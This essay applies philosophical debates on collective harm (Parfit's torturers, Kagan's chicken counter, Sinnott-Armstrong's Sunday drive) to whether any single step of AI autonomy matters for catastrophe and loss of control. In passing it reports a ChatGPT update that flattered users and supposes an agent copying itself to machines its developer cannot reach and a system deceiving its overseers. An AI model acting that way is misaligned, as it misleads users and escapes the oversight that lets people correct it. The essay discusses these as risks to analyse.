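# Whether any single small step of AI autonomy can make a difference to catastrophe

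## The puzzle of small steps and a large harm

Companies that build AI systems gradually let them do more without human approval. They add a tool, allow longer unattended work, or remove a human check. Each such decision is an autonomy step. Many people who study AI worry that enough autonomy steps could end in catastrophe, meaning harm to humanity on a very large scale, including a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Yet almost any one step looks too small to affect the danger. Moral philosophers have disagreed for decades about what a person should do when many acts together cause great harm but no single act seems to matter. They have studied this problem in voting, pollution and meat-eating, among other subjects.

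OpenAI's programming tool Codex is a convenient example because one company took all the steps and dated them. The original Codex, from 2021, was a model that turned plain language into computer code. It powered the first version of GitHub Copilot, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI — as an Agent* (2025). Copilot only made suggestions, which a programmer could accept or ignore. In May 2025 OpenAI gave the name Codex to an agent, an AI system that uses tools to act rather than only answering. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes a cloud agent that works on many tasks in parallel. It could edit files and run commands, but only inside a closed environment. In a safety document published the same day, OpenAI (2025) stated that each agent ran in its own container with no internet access.

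That restriction lasted eighteen days. On 3 June OpenAI began to let users give Codex internet access while it worked. By February 2026 the company was selling a way to direct several agents at once, and *Introducing the Codex app* described developers who trusted agents with projects lasting hours, days or weeks. In April, according to *Codex for almost everything*, Codex gained the ability to schedule future work for itself and wake up to continue it, so a task could run overnight unattended. In September, OpenAI offered outside developers the same infrastructure for agents that coordinate subagents and run for days, in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026).

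Someone at OpenAI could have had the same reassuring thought before each of these steps. Internet access could have seemed a small change because the agent already wrote and ran code, which people carried over to connected machines. Overnight work could have seemed small because the agent already had the internet and would only do the same things for a few more hours. Subagents could have seemed small because developers already ran several agents side by side. When each step is compared only with the one before it, no step looks like the one that matters.

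Users extend autonomy just as gradually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jump when a new model came out. Length of work is an imperfect measure of autonomy, as Anthropic concedes, and the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Still, these figures show no single moment when autonomy became large.

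### Two torturer cases

The best-known cases of this kind come from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), his chapter on what he called mistakes in moral mathematics sets out the puzzle with two examples about torturers.

In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims, one each. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn affects his own victim's pain by an amount the victim cannot notice. After the thousandth turn, the victim is in severe pain. In *Thought experiment 11*, Edmonds (2025) imagines one turn every ten seconds, so the torture takes a little under three hours.

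In the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand instruments. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and ends the day in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

In the Bad Old Days, it is easy to say what each torturer did, because he alone turned the switch that left his victim in agony. After the reorganisation, each torturer can truthfully say that nobody would have felt any better if he had stayed at home. Parfit thinks that he still acts just as wrongly as before, and few readers want to disagree, but it is hard to explain why his act is just as wrong.

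Torturers are a slightly misleading model for companies because they want their victims to suffer, and one can condemn them for that alone. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) offers a case without the cruelty. Thousands of factories release a toxin through tall smokestacks. The wind scatters it so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory, and one molecule more or less seems to make no difference to anyone's health. But many people breathe in enough molecules from all the factories together to fall ill. The owners only want to run their factories, so if any owner acts wrongly, it must be because of the illness. AI developers are in the same position as these owners.

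### The argument in premises

An act makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been better or worse without it. With that definition, the torturers' defence is as follows.

1. If an act makes no difference to an outcome, the act cannot be wrong because of that outcome.
2. No single torturer's act makes a difference to any victim's suffering.
3. So no torturer acts wrongly because of the victims' suffering, although together the torturers inflict terrible pain.

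If we replace "torturer's act" with "autonomy step" and "suffering" with "catastrophe", this argument becomes a full statement of the developer's reassuring thought. Its conclusion rules out only the criticism that most people would make first, that the act contributes to something dreadful. The act can still be criticised for other reasons, such as malice or a broken promise.

Philosophers who hold the no-difference view accept both premises and the conclusion that follows. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveyed the moral principles that might oblige an individual to cut greenhouse gas emissions and found no defensible one that does. But he still holds governments responsible for making a difference, as Fanciullo points out in *What Is the Point of Helping?* A developer who reasoned the same way could consistently ask for regulation of steps in AI autonomy while taking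 the next one.

Kagan disputes the claim that no single act makes a difference. He thinks that in cases like these an individual act might make a difference, and that this chance is enough to make the act wrong. Even where the harm seems to grow only by unnoticeable amounts, he argues that some step must make a difference.

Parfit mainly attacks the other premise, that an act can be wrong because of an outcome only if it makes a difference to that outcome. In his view, an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He also has a simpler reply, which he is inclined to believe, that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If so, each Harmless Torturer adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand victims, and the total is as great as the pain he used to inflict on one victim. But many people, including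 Kagan, find the idea of an unnoticeable increase in pain absurd, and Parfit prefers to rest his case on what the torturers do together.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, also denies that only difference-making counts, but she would not be satisfied with an appeal to participation in a group. If someone asks why they should hold back when things will go the same either way, telling them that holding back would keep them out of the group does not answer the question. Nefsky thinks an answer has to show how the act could influence the outcome. She proposes that an act can help to bring about a result, without being superfluous, even when it does not by itself determine which result occurs.

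The claim that no single act makes a difference is also supported by cases of pre-emption, in which something else would have brought about the same harm without the act. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who is offered a job in chemical weapons research and knows that another scientist will do equivalent work if he refuses. The job matters a great deal, but George's taking it makes no difference because the research goes ahead either way. A developer relies on pre-emption when it says that a rival would release the same feature next month. This excuse is different from saying that the step is tiny, and either could be true while the other was false.

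### Expected harm, and two ways for small acts to add up

The argument above is about what acts in fact do. People have to choose before they know that, and for choices under uncertainty the usual tool is expected harm: the size of a possible harm multiplied by the probability that the act brings it about. Parfit compares two risks. Most people would think it unreasonable to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. A nuclear engineer who faces the same chance of killing a million people is in a different position, since

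1,000,000 deaths × 1/1,000,000 = 1 expected death.

The engineer's act will almost certainly make no difference to anyone. But its expected harm is as great as that of an act certain to kill one person, and a million times as great as that of the act that put one life at the same risk. So the fact that an act will very probably change nothing does not show that it is harmless, just as it does not excuse someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger.

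The product is above zero only if the act has some chance of making a difference, and that depends on how the harm comes about. Kagan distinguishes two mechanisms.

In a triggering case, most contributions change nothing and one, or a few, set off the harm. Kagan's example is a fishing village on a small lake. If each villager keeps to a fixed catch, the stock renews itself indefinitely. When the villagers start taking one extra fish each, enough fish remain to breed for a while, but then somebody takes one too many and the population crashes. The number of contributions at which the harm occurs or grows is a threshold, and nobody in this village knows where it lies. Each fisher can say that his extra fish probably made no difference. But one fisher's extra fish does cause the crash, and nobody can tell beforehand whose it will be, so every extra fish carries some expected harm. A case may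 also have several thresholds, each with its own smaller disaster. A contribution is then more likely to hit a threshold but does less damage if it does.

In an imperceptible difference case, each contribution makes a physical change too small for anyone to notice, yet many together do noticeable harm. Kagan adapts Parfit's torturers to give a pure example. A machine with a thousand switches runs current through one victim, and a different person controls each switch. When the 778th person flips theirs, the current gets slightly stronger but the victim feels no difference, and the same is true of every other flip. If what matters is how the victim feels, no single flip has any chance of making things worse. The expected harm of each flip is therefore zero, even though the thousand flips together cause agony.

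This is a sorites series, a row of cases in which neighbours seem not to differ in some respect, though the first and last plainly do. The name comes from the old puzzle about a heap of sand that one can apparently never destroy by removing one grain at a time. Kagan takes the absurd result to show that some switch must make a difference. Nefsky regards the sorites as an unsolved paradox, which makes it a poor basis for a proof.

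Kagan thinks that many cases are probably mixtures of the two, and autonomy steps may well be too. An agent might be unable to do anything disastrous until it has one particular combination of tools, and whoever supplies the last of them would then be like the fisher who takes one fish too many. Each longer unattended run might also leave human reviewers a little less able to follow what the agent does, by an amount that no one could detect from one month to the next, which would be closer to the thousand switches.

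### Few developers, many steps

AI deployment departs from the Harmless Torturers in two respects, and both make the developer's reassuring thought harder to sustain.

The first is that there are few developers. Parfit needs a thousand torturers to make each one's contribution too small to notice. Only a handful of companies build the most capable agents, so their shares of whatever risk they create together cannot all be as small as a thousandth. A single decision can also affect a very large number of people. When Anthropic ran its study of autonomy in practice, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several plans so that an automated check reviews the actions in the user's place (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Two months later it extended the change to most of its Claude apps.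 Users can still choose another setting, but changing a default is like pressing the Harmless Torturer's button, which makes a small adjustment to each of a great many instruments.

The other difference is that each developer takes many steps, whereas a Harmless Torturer presses a button only once. OpenAI took every step in the Codex sequence itself. This makes a developer look more like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who turns the same switch a thousand times. Parfit condemns that torturer for the thousand turns taken together. Unlike the torturer, who knows where the turns lead, a developer does not know whether its steps lead to a catastrophe. If they do, the developer cannot divide the blame for its own earlier steps among many other people.

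## The case that one step makes no difference

The best-known defence of the no-difference view is Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault*, in which he imagines driving a gas-guzzling sports utility vehicle on a fine Sunday afternoon, just for pleasure. He chose this example so that nothing important would excuse the emissions. He believes that global warming is a grave problem and allows that it may be morally better to leave the car at home, but he denies that anyone has an obligation to do so.

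His main argument is that the drive does not cause the harm, because greenhouse gases are harmless in small quantities. The warming will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and the drive would not produce it if few other people emitted anything. The exhaust may raise the global temperature infinitesimally, but warming hurts people through storms, floods and heat waves, and nobody could trace any of these to one Sunday drive. He likens the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is about to flood after heavy rain.

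Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, calculates that burning a gallon of fuel is like adding one drop of water to a flood a metre deep and more than 40 times the size of Vatican City. At twenty drops to the millilitre, that flood already holds about 350 trillion drops. Vance thinks the added drop most plausibly does no extra harm.

People can still do wrong by joining in a harm that would happen without them, and Sinnott-Armstrong gives an example. Five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger trapped inside, and three would be enough. Somebody who joins them makes no difference, yet he plainly acts wrongly. Sinnott-Armstrong says this is because the newcomer intends the harm and because his act is unusual, which is why we pick it out as a cause. Someone who goes for a Sunday drive doesn't intend harm and isn't doing anything unusual.

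Vance doubts that intention matters so much. In his version, the people behind the car only want some light exercise, though they foresee what will happen to the passenger, and a passing jogger joins in for the same reason. It still seems wrong to push. Sinnott-Armstrong offers a counterexample to the principle that one must not join a group whose acts together cause harm. Everyone in an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, and one more person says loudly that he wishes everyone would be quiet. Vance replies that this seems innocent only because little is at stake. If the speaker knew that the noise would make a courier carrying a kidney to a dying patient miss her flight, he ought to stay quiet.

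AI developers are more like the people pushing the car for exercise than like the murderers, since they want to sell a useful product. But the people pushing the car can see the cliff, while a developer may be less sure that catastrophe lies ahead. Vance accepts that the duty to hold back weakens as the harm becomes less certain, and he applies it only where holding back requires little sacrifice. Some writers think catastrophe is nearly certain if companies build superhuman AI, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). For a developer that is less sure, and that would lose a good deal by delaying a release, Vance's principle is a weaker reason against an autonomy step than against pushing the car.

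### Emergent harm and the duty of governments

In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018), Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that nobody is morally required to give up reasonable amounts of emissions, even when these serve only their own enjoyment, though holding back may still be "optimal or virtuous" (quoted in Improbable Research's *'JoyGuzzling'*, 2018). In their view, dangerous climate change is an emergent phenomenon, a property of large quantities of gas that individual molecules do not have even to a tiny degree. Similarly, a single molecule of oil is not slightly slimy, and plucking one hair makes no difference to whether a man is bald.

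Chappell, in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), finds this argument deeply bizarre. One molecule alone has no emergent properties, but it does not follow that adding one to a large collection never changes what the collection does. Water needs at least 275 molecules to form the crystal structure of ice, so the 275th can make a difference. If an engine fails with a little oil but runs with a lot, some amount in between must be the smallest that is enough. The reply works best for harms that, like engine failure, either happen or do not. Permanent loss of control over AI systems might be such a harm, or it might, like baldness, have no sharp boundary.

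Sinnott-Armstrong holds governments responsible instead, because the problem is on their scale. If a bridge is unsafe, the government ought to repair it. If it doesn't, a citizen has no duty to fill in one crack, even though the bridge would be safe if everyone filled in one. The citizen's duty is to press the government to act, and Sinnott-Armstrong thinks someone can do that while still enjoying the drive they are campaigning to make illegal.

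Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, draws a similar distinction using the example of a stampede. Everyone in the crowd holds a button, and once more than half have pressed theirs, a device puts them all painlessly to sleep and the stampede ends. Anyone who stops running before then will be trampled to death. So each person should press the button and keep running, although the crowd as a whole ought to stop. The developer who asks for regulation while taking the next step could reason in the same way.

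Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, doubts that Sinnott-Armstrong can coherently combine the two claims. One difficulty is that political acts are often just as small. Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that it is hard to believe one ordinary person's signature on a petition will change a government's decision. A leading AI developer has more influence than an ordinary petitioner, because governments listen to it. But a company important enough to influence policy can hardly claim that its own contribution to risk is negligible.

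### Three grounds for calling a step harmless

The debate about the Sunday drive includes three separate excuses: the effect may be too small to count, the act may be very unlikely to be the one that triggers the harm, or the harm may happen anyway. Reassurances about AI autonomy can mix these up too.

Any one of these excuses can apply when the others don't. Parfit's torturer in the Bad Old Days moves his victim's switch by an unnoticeable amount. The effect doesn't depend on chance, and nobody else will turn the switch if he stops, so his only excuse is that the effect is so small. Parfit's nuclear engineer can say only that the accident probably won't happen. The sixth person behind the car pushes as hard as anyone else, and the car is sure to go over, but he can say that it would have gone over without him.

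Critics therefore need to know which excuse they are answering. If a company says that an extra hour of unattended work changes too little to matter, what rivals are doing is irrelevant, and critics should look at what the hour changes, how many users it affects, and whether it adds to earlier changes that also went unnoticed.

A company that calls its step toward AI autonomy unlikely to trigger a catastrophe concedes that it might, so the size of the catastrophe matters as much as the odds. In *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, Gesang (2020) considers the small chance that a drive from Mannheim to Cologne might push the climate past a tipping point. He thinks the low odds almost cancel out the enormous damage, but he also thinks nobody can estimate how much harm climate change will do, so the expected harm of the drive can't be calculated. If nobody can calculate the expected harm of the company's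 step either, the company has no basis for calling it negligible.

Budolfson gives the strongest version of the excuse that the harm would come anyway. Even if your drive did tip the climate over a threshold, so many other people are emitting at the same time that somebody else would have tipped it essentially at once. He compares this to an asteroid that will certainly destroy the Earth because too few people will cooperate to stop it. Each person who travels to Kansas and fires a ray gun at it delays the destruction by a thousandth of a second. A million people doing this would delay it by less than seventeen minutes, and Budolfson thinks nobody has to give up their remaining days with their family to add a thousandth of a second.

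If he is right, a driver has practically no chance of making a difference even if the climate has many thresholds. Nefsky finds one exception. Global emissions might peak just as they reach a threshold, then decline. No later driver would have crossed that threshold, so each drive would have made a difference. She considers this highly unlikely, but it leaves a tiny chance.

The excuse is much weaker for a small group than for a crowd. There are billions of drivers, so if one car stayed parked, the others would emit as much exhaust as it would have within a fraction of a second. But if one of the handful of leading AI developers declined to take a step, it could be months before another took it, and somebody might find the fault in the meantime. If the others had also stopped, the step might never be taken. Budolfson also limits his argument to acts that people could give up only by making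 a significant sacrifice, in a world where nearly everyone else refuses to cooperate. He calls it free-riding to refuse to do your part when most others are doing theirs. A developer that relies on his argument therefore needs evidence about what its rivals would do.

### Iterative deployment

All three excuses amount at most to the claim that a step does no harm. Developers also argue that small steps make the whole process safer. In what they call iterative deployment, a company releases a limited system, watches what goes wrong when people use it, repairs the faults and then releases something more powerful. Developers cannot test in advance for everything that millions of users will try. A fault in a weak system usually does limited damage, and the company can often withdraw the change. If the company waited and released a far more capable system all at once, the faults would appear together,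 among people with no experience of anything similar.

OpenAI made this case in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once thought of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, as arriving at a single moment, but had come to see it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI accepted that if progress came in a sudden leap, developers would instead need to treat present systems with far more caution than their apparent power justifies. It had taken that approach with its early language model GPT-2, which it at first held back.

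Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly assumes that general capabilities will grow without large jumps as computing power and research effort increase, which would let researchers test their safety methods as they go. Anthropic's 2026 study of agents in use concluded that effective oversight will require new ways of monitoring agents after release.

The approach worked fairly well in April 2025. OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT on 25 April, and the new version was alarmingly flattering to users. The company's measurements before release had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. Users soon noticed the flattery, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

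This is an argument that a step makes a difference for the better, which is in tension with the claim that the same step is negligible. A developer learns about new dangers from a release mainly because it lets the system do something new or lets many more people use it. Those same changes add risk, so a step too small to add any will usually not reveal much.

Developers also need time to learn from each step before taking many more. Codex gained internet access eighteen days after its launch. If a developer took a step every eighteen days and a fault took sixty days to surface, the developer would take three more steps before discovering it, and might have to undo all of them to fix it. The later Codex steps that OpenAI announced in 2026 were months apart, which leaves more time to find faults. But somebody also has to look for them. An agent that works overnight, or directs several others,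 produces more than its user is likely to read, and a developer that drops a human check loses one of its ways of finding faults. If AI speeds up research, capabilities could also grow too fast for anyone to learn from each stage, even without a sudden jump.

Faults that appear only above some level of capability or freedom are harder still. Suppose first that a system has a dangerous fault and that each release gives the developer a 30 per cent chance of discovering it. The chance that the fault is still hidden after ten releases is

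0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 per cent. Those are good odds, and they come from taking many small steps. Now suppose that the fault appears only when an agent can work online for days without supervision, and that the tenth release is the first to allow this. The first nine releases have no chance of exposing it. The developer would have seen nine uneventful releases whether or not the fault was there, so they are no evidence that the tenth is free of it. They may well make the tenth look safe all the same.

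Small steps can still help at that point if the fault first appears in a mild form. If an agent deletes one user's files, for example, its developer has a warning and time to withdraw the release. But if the first sign is that an agent has copied itself to machines the developer cannot reach, withdrawing the release will not remove those copies.

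## Kagan's argument that some step must matter

Nine releases can be uneventful and the tenth disastrous. Kagan thinks that most cases in this debate are similar, in that nearly all of the acts do nothing, and that this is no defence of any of them. He argues on behalf of consequentialists, who judge an act only by how its outcome compares with those of the alternatives. The Harmless Torturers case is especially awkward for consequentialists, because they want to condemn each torturer for the agony but can't if the agony would have been the same without him. Other moral theorists can condemn him for his motives or for joining in.

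Kagan rejects the idea of dividing the total harm by the number of people and holding each responsible for an equal share, because that share may have nothing to do with what one person's act changed. Suppose that five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. The fifth rescuer added nothing, and could instead have gone elsewhere to save one other person, who dies. Yet each rescuer's share is five lives, so by that measure the fifth did more good by joining in than by saving the other person.

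Kagan instead tries to show that each act might change the outcome. He appeals to expected harm in triggering cases. That appeal fails in pure imperceptible difference cases, so he argues that such cases are impossible.

### The chicken counter

Kagan's main example is the butcher's counter in a supermarket. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a customer gains by eating it instead of something vegetarian. If the butcher ordered a replacement from the farm every time he sold a chicken, each purchase would plainly do more harm than good. Real butchers don't reorder after every sale. Suppose that this one orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25.

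Now imagine a light above the counter. It is normally green, turns yellow when 24 chickens have gone since the last order, and flashes red when somebody takes the 25th. A customer who sees green can buy a chicken knowing that it will make no difference. A customer who sees yellow knows that one more sale will condemn another 25 birds. Actual counters have no such light, so a customer knows only that there is a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths:

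25 deaths × 1/25 = 1 death.

The purchase will very probably change nothing, but its expected harm is one chicken's death, the same as if the butcher killed a bird to order.

The customer doesn't need to know the size of the crate. If it held 144 chickens, the chance would be 1 in 144 and the harm 144 deaths, so the expected harm would again be one death. Kagan thinks the chance and the size of the harm must roughly balance like this, because a butcher who let his orders drift away from his sales would either run out of chickens or throw away more and more of them. He thinks the same reasoning covers suppliers and farms, which work in larger batches. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disagrees, arguing that real supply chains have enough slack to push the expected effect of one purchase far below the average effect.

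The general formula covers any case in which n people act and one of the acts triggers the harm. Let B be the size of the total extra harm and g the size of the total extra benefit, both written as positive numbers. Each person is certain to produce a benefit of g/n and has a 1 in n chance of triggering all of the harm. Compared with holding back, the expected value of acting is

(1/n)(g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n)(g/n) = (g − B)/n.

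Kagan writes B with a plus sign, as though it were negative, but then compares it with g as though it were positive. Subtracting B throughout corrects this error and does not change his conclusion that the expected value of each act is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total benefit.

Suppose, for example, that the pleasure of eating a chicken is worth 0.4 of the suffering of one chicken. With 25 buyers, g is 10 and B is 25, so each purchase has an expected value of

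(10 − 25)/25 = −0.6.

On average, the buyer gains 0.4 and the chickens lose 1.

Kagan's reasoning leads him to condemn many acts that turn out well. In the example, 24 buyers out of 25 enjoy their dinner without harming any chicken, and Kagan would still have told them not to buy it. He admits that this needs some justification but doesn't try to give one, and he avoids calling the purchases wrong or forbidden. His formula also gives him grounds to condemn an act only if B is greater than g. A developer could accept that its next autonomy step carries some expected harm and still defend the step by the good it expects AI to do. This defence differs from calling the step negligible, because the developer would have to weigh the harm against the good.

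### Why the size of the group matters

Kagan goes on to explain that the story of the 25th buyer is a simplification. Suppose that exactly 25 people buy a chicken today. The last purchase triggers the butcher's order, but if the third buyer had not bought one, only 24 chickens would have been sold and the butcher would have ordered nothing. The same is true of every other buyer, so all 25 made a difference.

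Suppose instead that 67 people buy one. The butcher orders two crates, as he would have if he had sold 66. No single buyer made a difference, not even the 50th, whose purchase turned the light red. If that buyer had stayed at home, the next customer would have turned it red a moment later.

So a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, wherever the buyer stood in the queue. A customer with no special information has no reason to think any remainder is likelier than another, so the chance of this is 1 in 25. In that case, staying away would have spared 25 chickens, so the expected harm of a purchase is still one chicken.

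The same correction applies to the fishing village. If just enough villagers take an extra fish to crash the fish population, each of them could have prevented the crash by not taking one. If a dozen more villagers also take one, nobody could have prevented the crash alone, including the villager whose fish triggered it.

All of this depends on the customer's ignorance. Kagan imagines the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption calling to prove that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. One more purchase would make 67, so it can't cause any deaths, and its expected harm is zero. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to it, leaving aside any effect on what other shoppers do. Expected harm therefore differs from a share of the total harm, since dividing the 50 deaths among 67 buyers would still assign this customer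 about three-quarters of a chicken.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, points out that as people gain partial knowledge of where the thresholds are and what others will do, the expected harm of their own act usually falls, though it rises in the rare case where they are right at a threshold. A developer with good evidence that it was far from any dangerous threshold would therefore have an excuse for its next step. But it can't know before it investigates whether the evidence will excuse the step or count heavily against it.

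### The proof about the thousand switches

None of this helps with the machine whose thousand switches each make an unnoticeable difference, so that the expected harm of each flip seems to be zero. Kagan replies that such a machine is logically impossible, and he proves it by assuming that the machine exists and deriving a contradiction.

1. With no switches on, the victim is in no pain. Asked "are you in pain?", the victim answers no.
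2. Assume that every state of the machine feels exactly like the one before it. Then the victim must give the same answer in both, because a different answer would show that the two felt different.
3. So the victim answers no with one switch on, and therefore with two, and so on up to a thousand.
4. But with a thousand switches on, the victim is in agony and answers yes.

The assumption in the second line must be false. Two neighbouring states somewhere in the row feel different, and whoever flips the switch between them changes how the victim feels. The proof also works with a million weaker switches instead of a thousand, and the ends don't have to be as far apart as comfort and agony. For any two states that the victim can tell apart, one can ask at each point between them whether it feels like the first or the last, and the answer has to change somewhere.

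Kagan expects the victim's answers to change gradually from switch to switch. The victim says no firmly, then says no with less confidence, then isn't sure, then mentions a very mild discomfort. Perhaps someone who would complain ten times out of a hundred in one state would complain eleven times out of a hundred in the next. Kagan thinks people suppose there is no change at all because such a small change is easy to miss. People who find it hard to believe that some step must matter may also be picturing a victim who says "no pain" at one switch and screams at the next.

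If Kagan is right, the thousand switches are a triggering case with many small triggers instead of one large one. Each person who flips a switch has some chance of making the pain worse, so the reasoning from the chicken counter applies. He answers the question in his title, "Do I make a difference?", with "I might," and concludes that every collective case of this kind is a triggering case.

The proof treats the victim's answers as evidence of how the victim feels. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence*, had already given a more careful version of a similar argument. As Hedden describes it, their patient has unlimited time to try every setting repeatedly, writing down the best available description of the pain each time. This deals with the worry that someone might give different answers on different occasions, but not with Hedden and Nefsky's worry that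 tissue damage or something else the patient doesn't feel might affect the answers. Kagan replies that the answers are immediate, spontaneous reports of an experience, so a difference between them shows a difference in the experience. Hedden doubts that people can make their reports depend only on the experience.

### Comparing neighbours with a third state

One objection is that if the victim can go back and forth between 66 switches and 67 without ever noticing a change, it is unclear in what sense the two feel different. Kagan answers that the victim might still tell them apart by comparing each with a third state, such as the one with no switches on, and finding that 66 feels like that state but 67 doesn't. Similarly, two complicated geometrical figures may look identical until someone compares each with a third.

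Some people may prefer to call a difference "imperceptible" if it never shows up in a direct comparison. Kagan doesn't mind, as long as they accept that the victim feels different in the two states. He was worried about acts that together make someone feel much worse even though no single act changes how that person feels at all.

Kagan says he has not solved the sorites paradox. His proof implies that if someone builds up a heap of sand grain by grain, some grain must make a visible difference, but a pile can look slightly bigger without having just become a heap. In the same way, one flip can make a victim feel slightly worse even if no flip takes the victim from "not in pain" to "in pain". Nefsky objects that Kagan dismisses the paradox too quickly.

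### One catastrophe instead of many batches

The first stage of the argument applies to AI as follows. Suppose that taking enough autonomy steps would lead developers to a catastrophe, and that nobody knows how many steps are enough. Then the total might reach that number only because of the next step, so the next step carries some expected harm.

The arithmetic of the chicken example doesn't carry over so easily to AI autonomy. When a chicken purchase is less likely to trigger a new order, the order it triggers is larger, so the expected harm per purchase stays the same. But a catastrophe is a single event that doesn't get bigger if it takes more steps to reach. If the threshold lies somewhere among 10,000 steps instead of 100, each step has roughly a hundredth of the chance of making the difference, and the harm stays the same. The expected harm of one step therefore depends on how many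 steps there are, which nobody knows, and on what counts as one step. If a company splits a release into ten smaller ones, each may carry a tenth of the expected harm, but the ten together are as dangerous as the original release unless the company learns something along the way.

Elections are a closer comparison than chickens, because there is one result and a single vote might decide it. Parfit considers an American presidential election in which a voter in a large marginal state has about one chance in a hundred million of changing the winner. With two hundred million Americans, the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is

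200,000,000 × average benefit per person ÷ 100,000,000 = 2 × average benefit per person.

Voting is therefore worthwhile if the average American would gain more than half as much as the voter loses in trouble. The reasoning applies even to a single event, as long as somebody can estimate the chance. Parfit warns that the estimate is difficult and that one shouldn't assume every pattern of votes is equally likely.

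Hedden shows what follows from an assumption of that kind. Suppose that each of 100 developers can take one step, and that one developer thinks the number of others who will take theirs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The total will be from 1 to 100 if it takes its own step and from 0 to 99 if it doesn't. Each total from 1 to 99 is equally likely either way, so the step only replaces a 1 in 100 chance that nobody acts with a 1 in 100 chance that everyone does. The expected harm of the step is therefore a hundredth of the difference in harm between those two outcomes, whether the harm comes all at once or in batches, and wherever the threshold is.

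This is good news for Kagan, but it has two conditions that the chicken counter meets more easily than AI does. One is that the full set of steps would in fact cause the harm. The butcher's restocking makes sure of that, since he can't go on selling chickens without ordering more. Nobody can be sure that the autonomy steps developers will ever take include enough to cause a catastrophe. If q is the probability that they do, the expected harm of one step becomes

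q × B/n.

With invented figures of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe (q), a billion deaths and 100 steps, the result is 500,000 expected deaths per step. A sceptic who puts q at one in a million would get 10.

The other condition is ignorance about what the others will do, but a leading AI developer knows a good deal about its rivals. Suppose it is sure that at least 50 of the other 99 will take their steps, but has no idea how many more will. If the threshold is 50 or lower, its own step makes no difference. If the threshold is higher, the chance that its step is decisive doubles to 1 in 50. So knowing that others will take their steps is an excuse only if enough of them will do so to cause the catastrophe without the developer's own step.

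Some steps may each risk catastrophe on their own, rather than by adding up to a threshold. In a footnote, Kagan mentions cases in which each act has its own chance of triggering the harm, whatever other people do. The size of the group is then irrelevant, and only the person who triggers the harm makes a difference. Long unattended runs of an AI agent might be like this if each run carried its own small risk of going badly wrong. Parfit's nuclear engineers face risks of this sort. If each of many components in each of many reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, the world would soon have run that risk a million times, and there would fairly soon be a disaster.

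But Parfit stipulates the failure rate, and engineers can estimate one by testing components. AI developers have much less to go on. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI presents these safety cases as a goal, and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An observer could work out the size of the butcher's crates by watching him reorder for a month, but nobody can find the threshold for a catastrophe this way, because it would mean watching several catastrophes.

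### Who would report a catastrophe?

The second stage needs a series of neighbouring states and a question whose answer differs between the first and the last. Autonomy easily provides both. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice developers make separately from how capable an agent is, and defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Suppose a thousand small steps lead from the first level to the last, and at each step the user is asked, "Do you decide what the agent does next?" An operator says yes and an observer says no, so the answer must change between two neighbouring steps.

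That shows only that some step reduces what the user decides, which is not in itself a catastrophe. For a catastrophe, the question would have to be something like "Have people permanently lost control of AI systems?", and it is unclear who could answer it. Kagan's victim is the best possible witness because the harm consists in how the victim feels, but losing control is not a feeling. A company's staff might keep answering no for months after people had lost control, because they were checking the wrong thing or because the system was deceiving them. They might also change their answer when nothing about the system had changed. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody could answer the question.

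A change in what people report about AI is therefore weaker evidence than a change in what the torture victim says. Developers do give the kind of hedged answer that Kagan expects between a firm no and a firm yes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra, then an upcoming model, "may meet" the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. But this was an inference from evidence about what a model could do rather than a report of harm, and a careful evaluator can get such an inference wrong in either direction.

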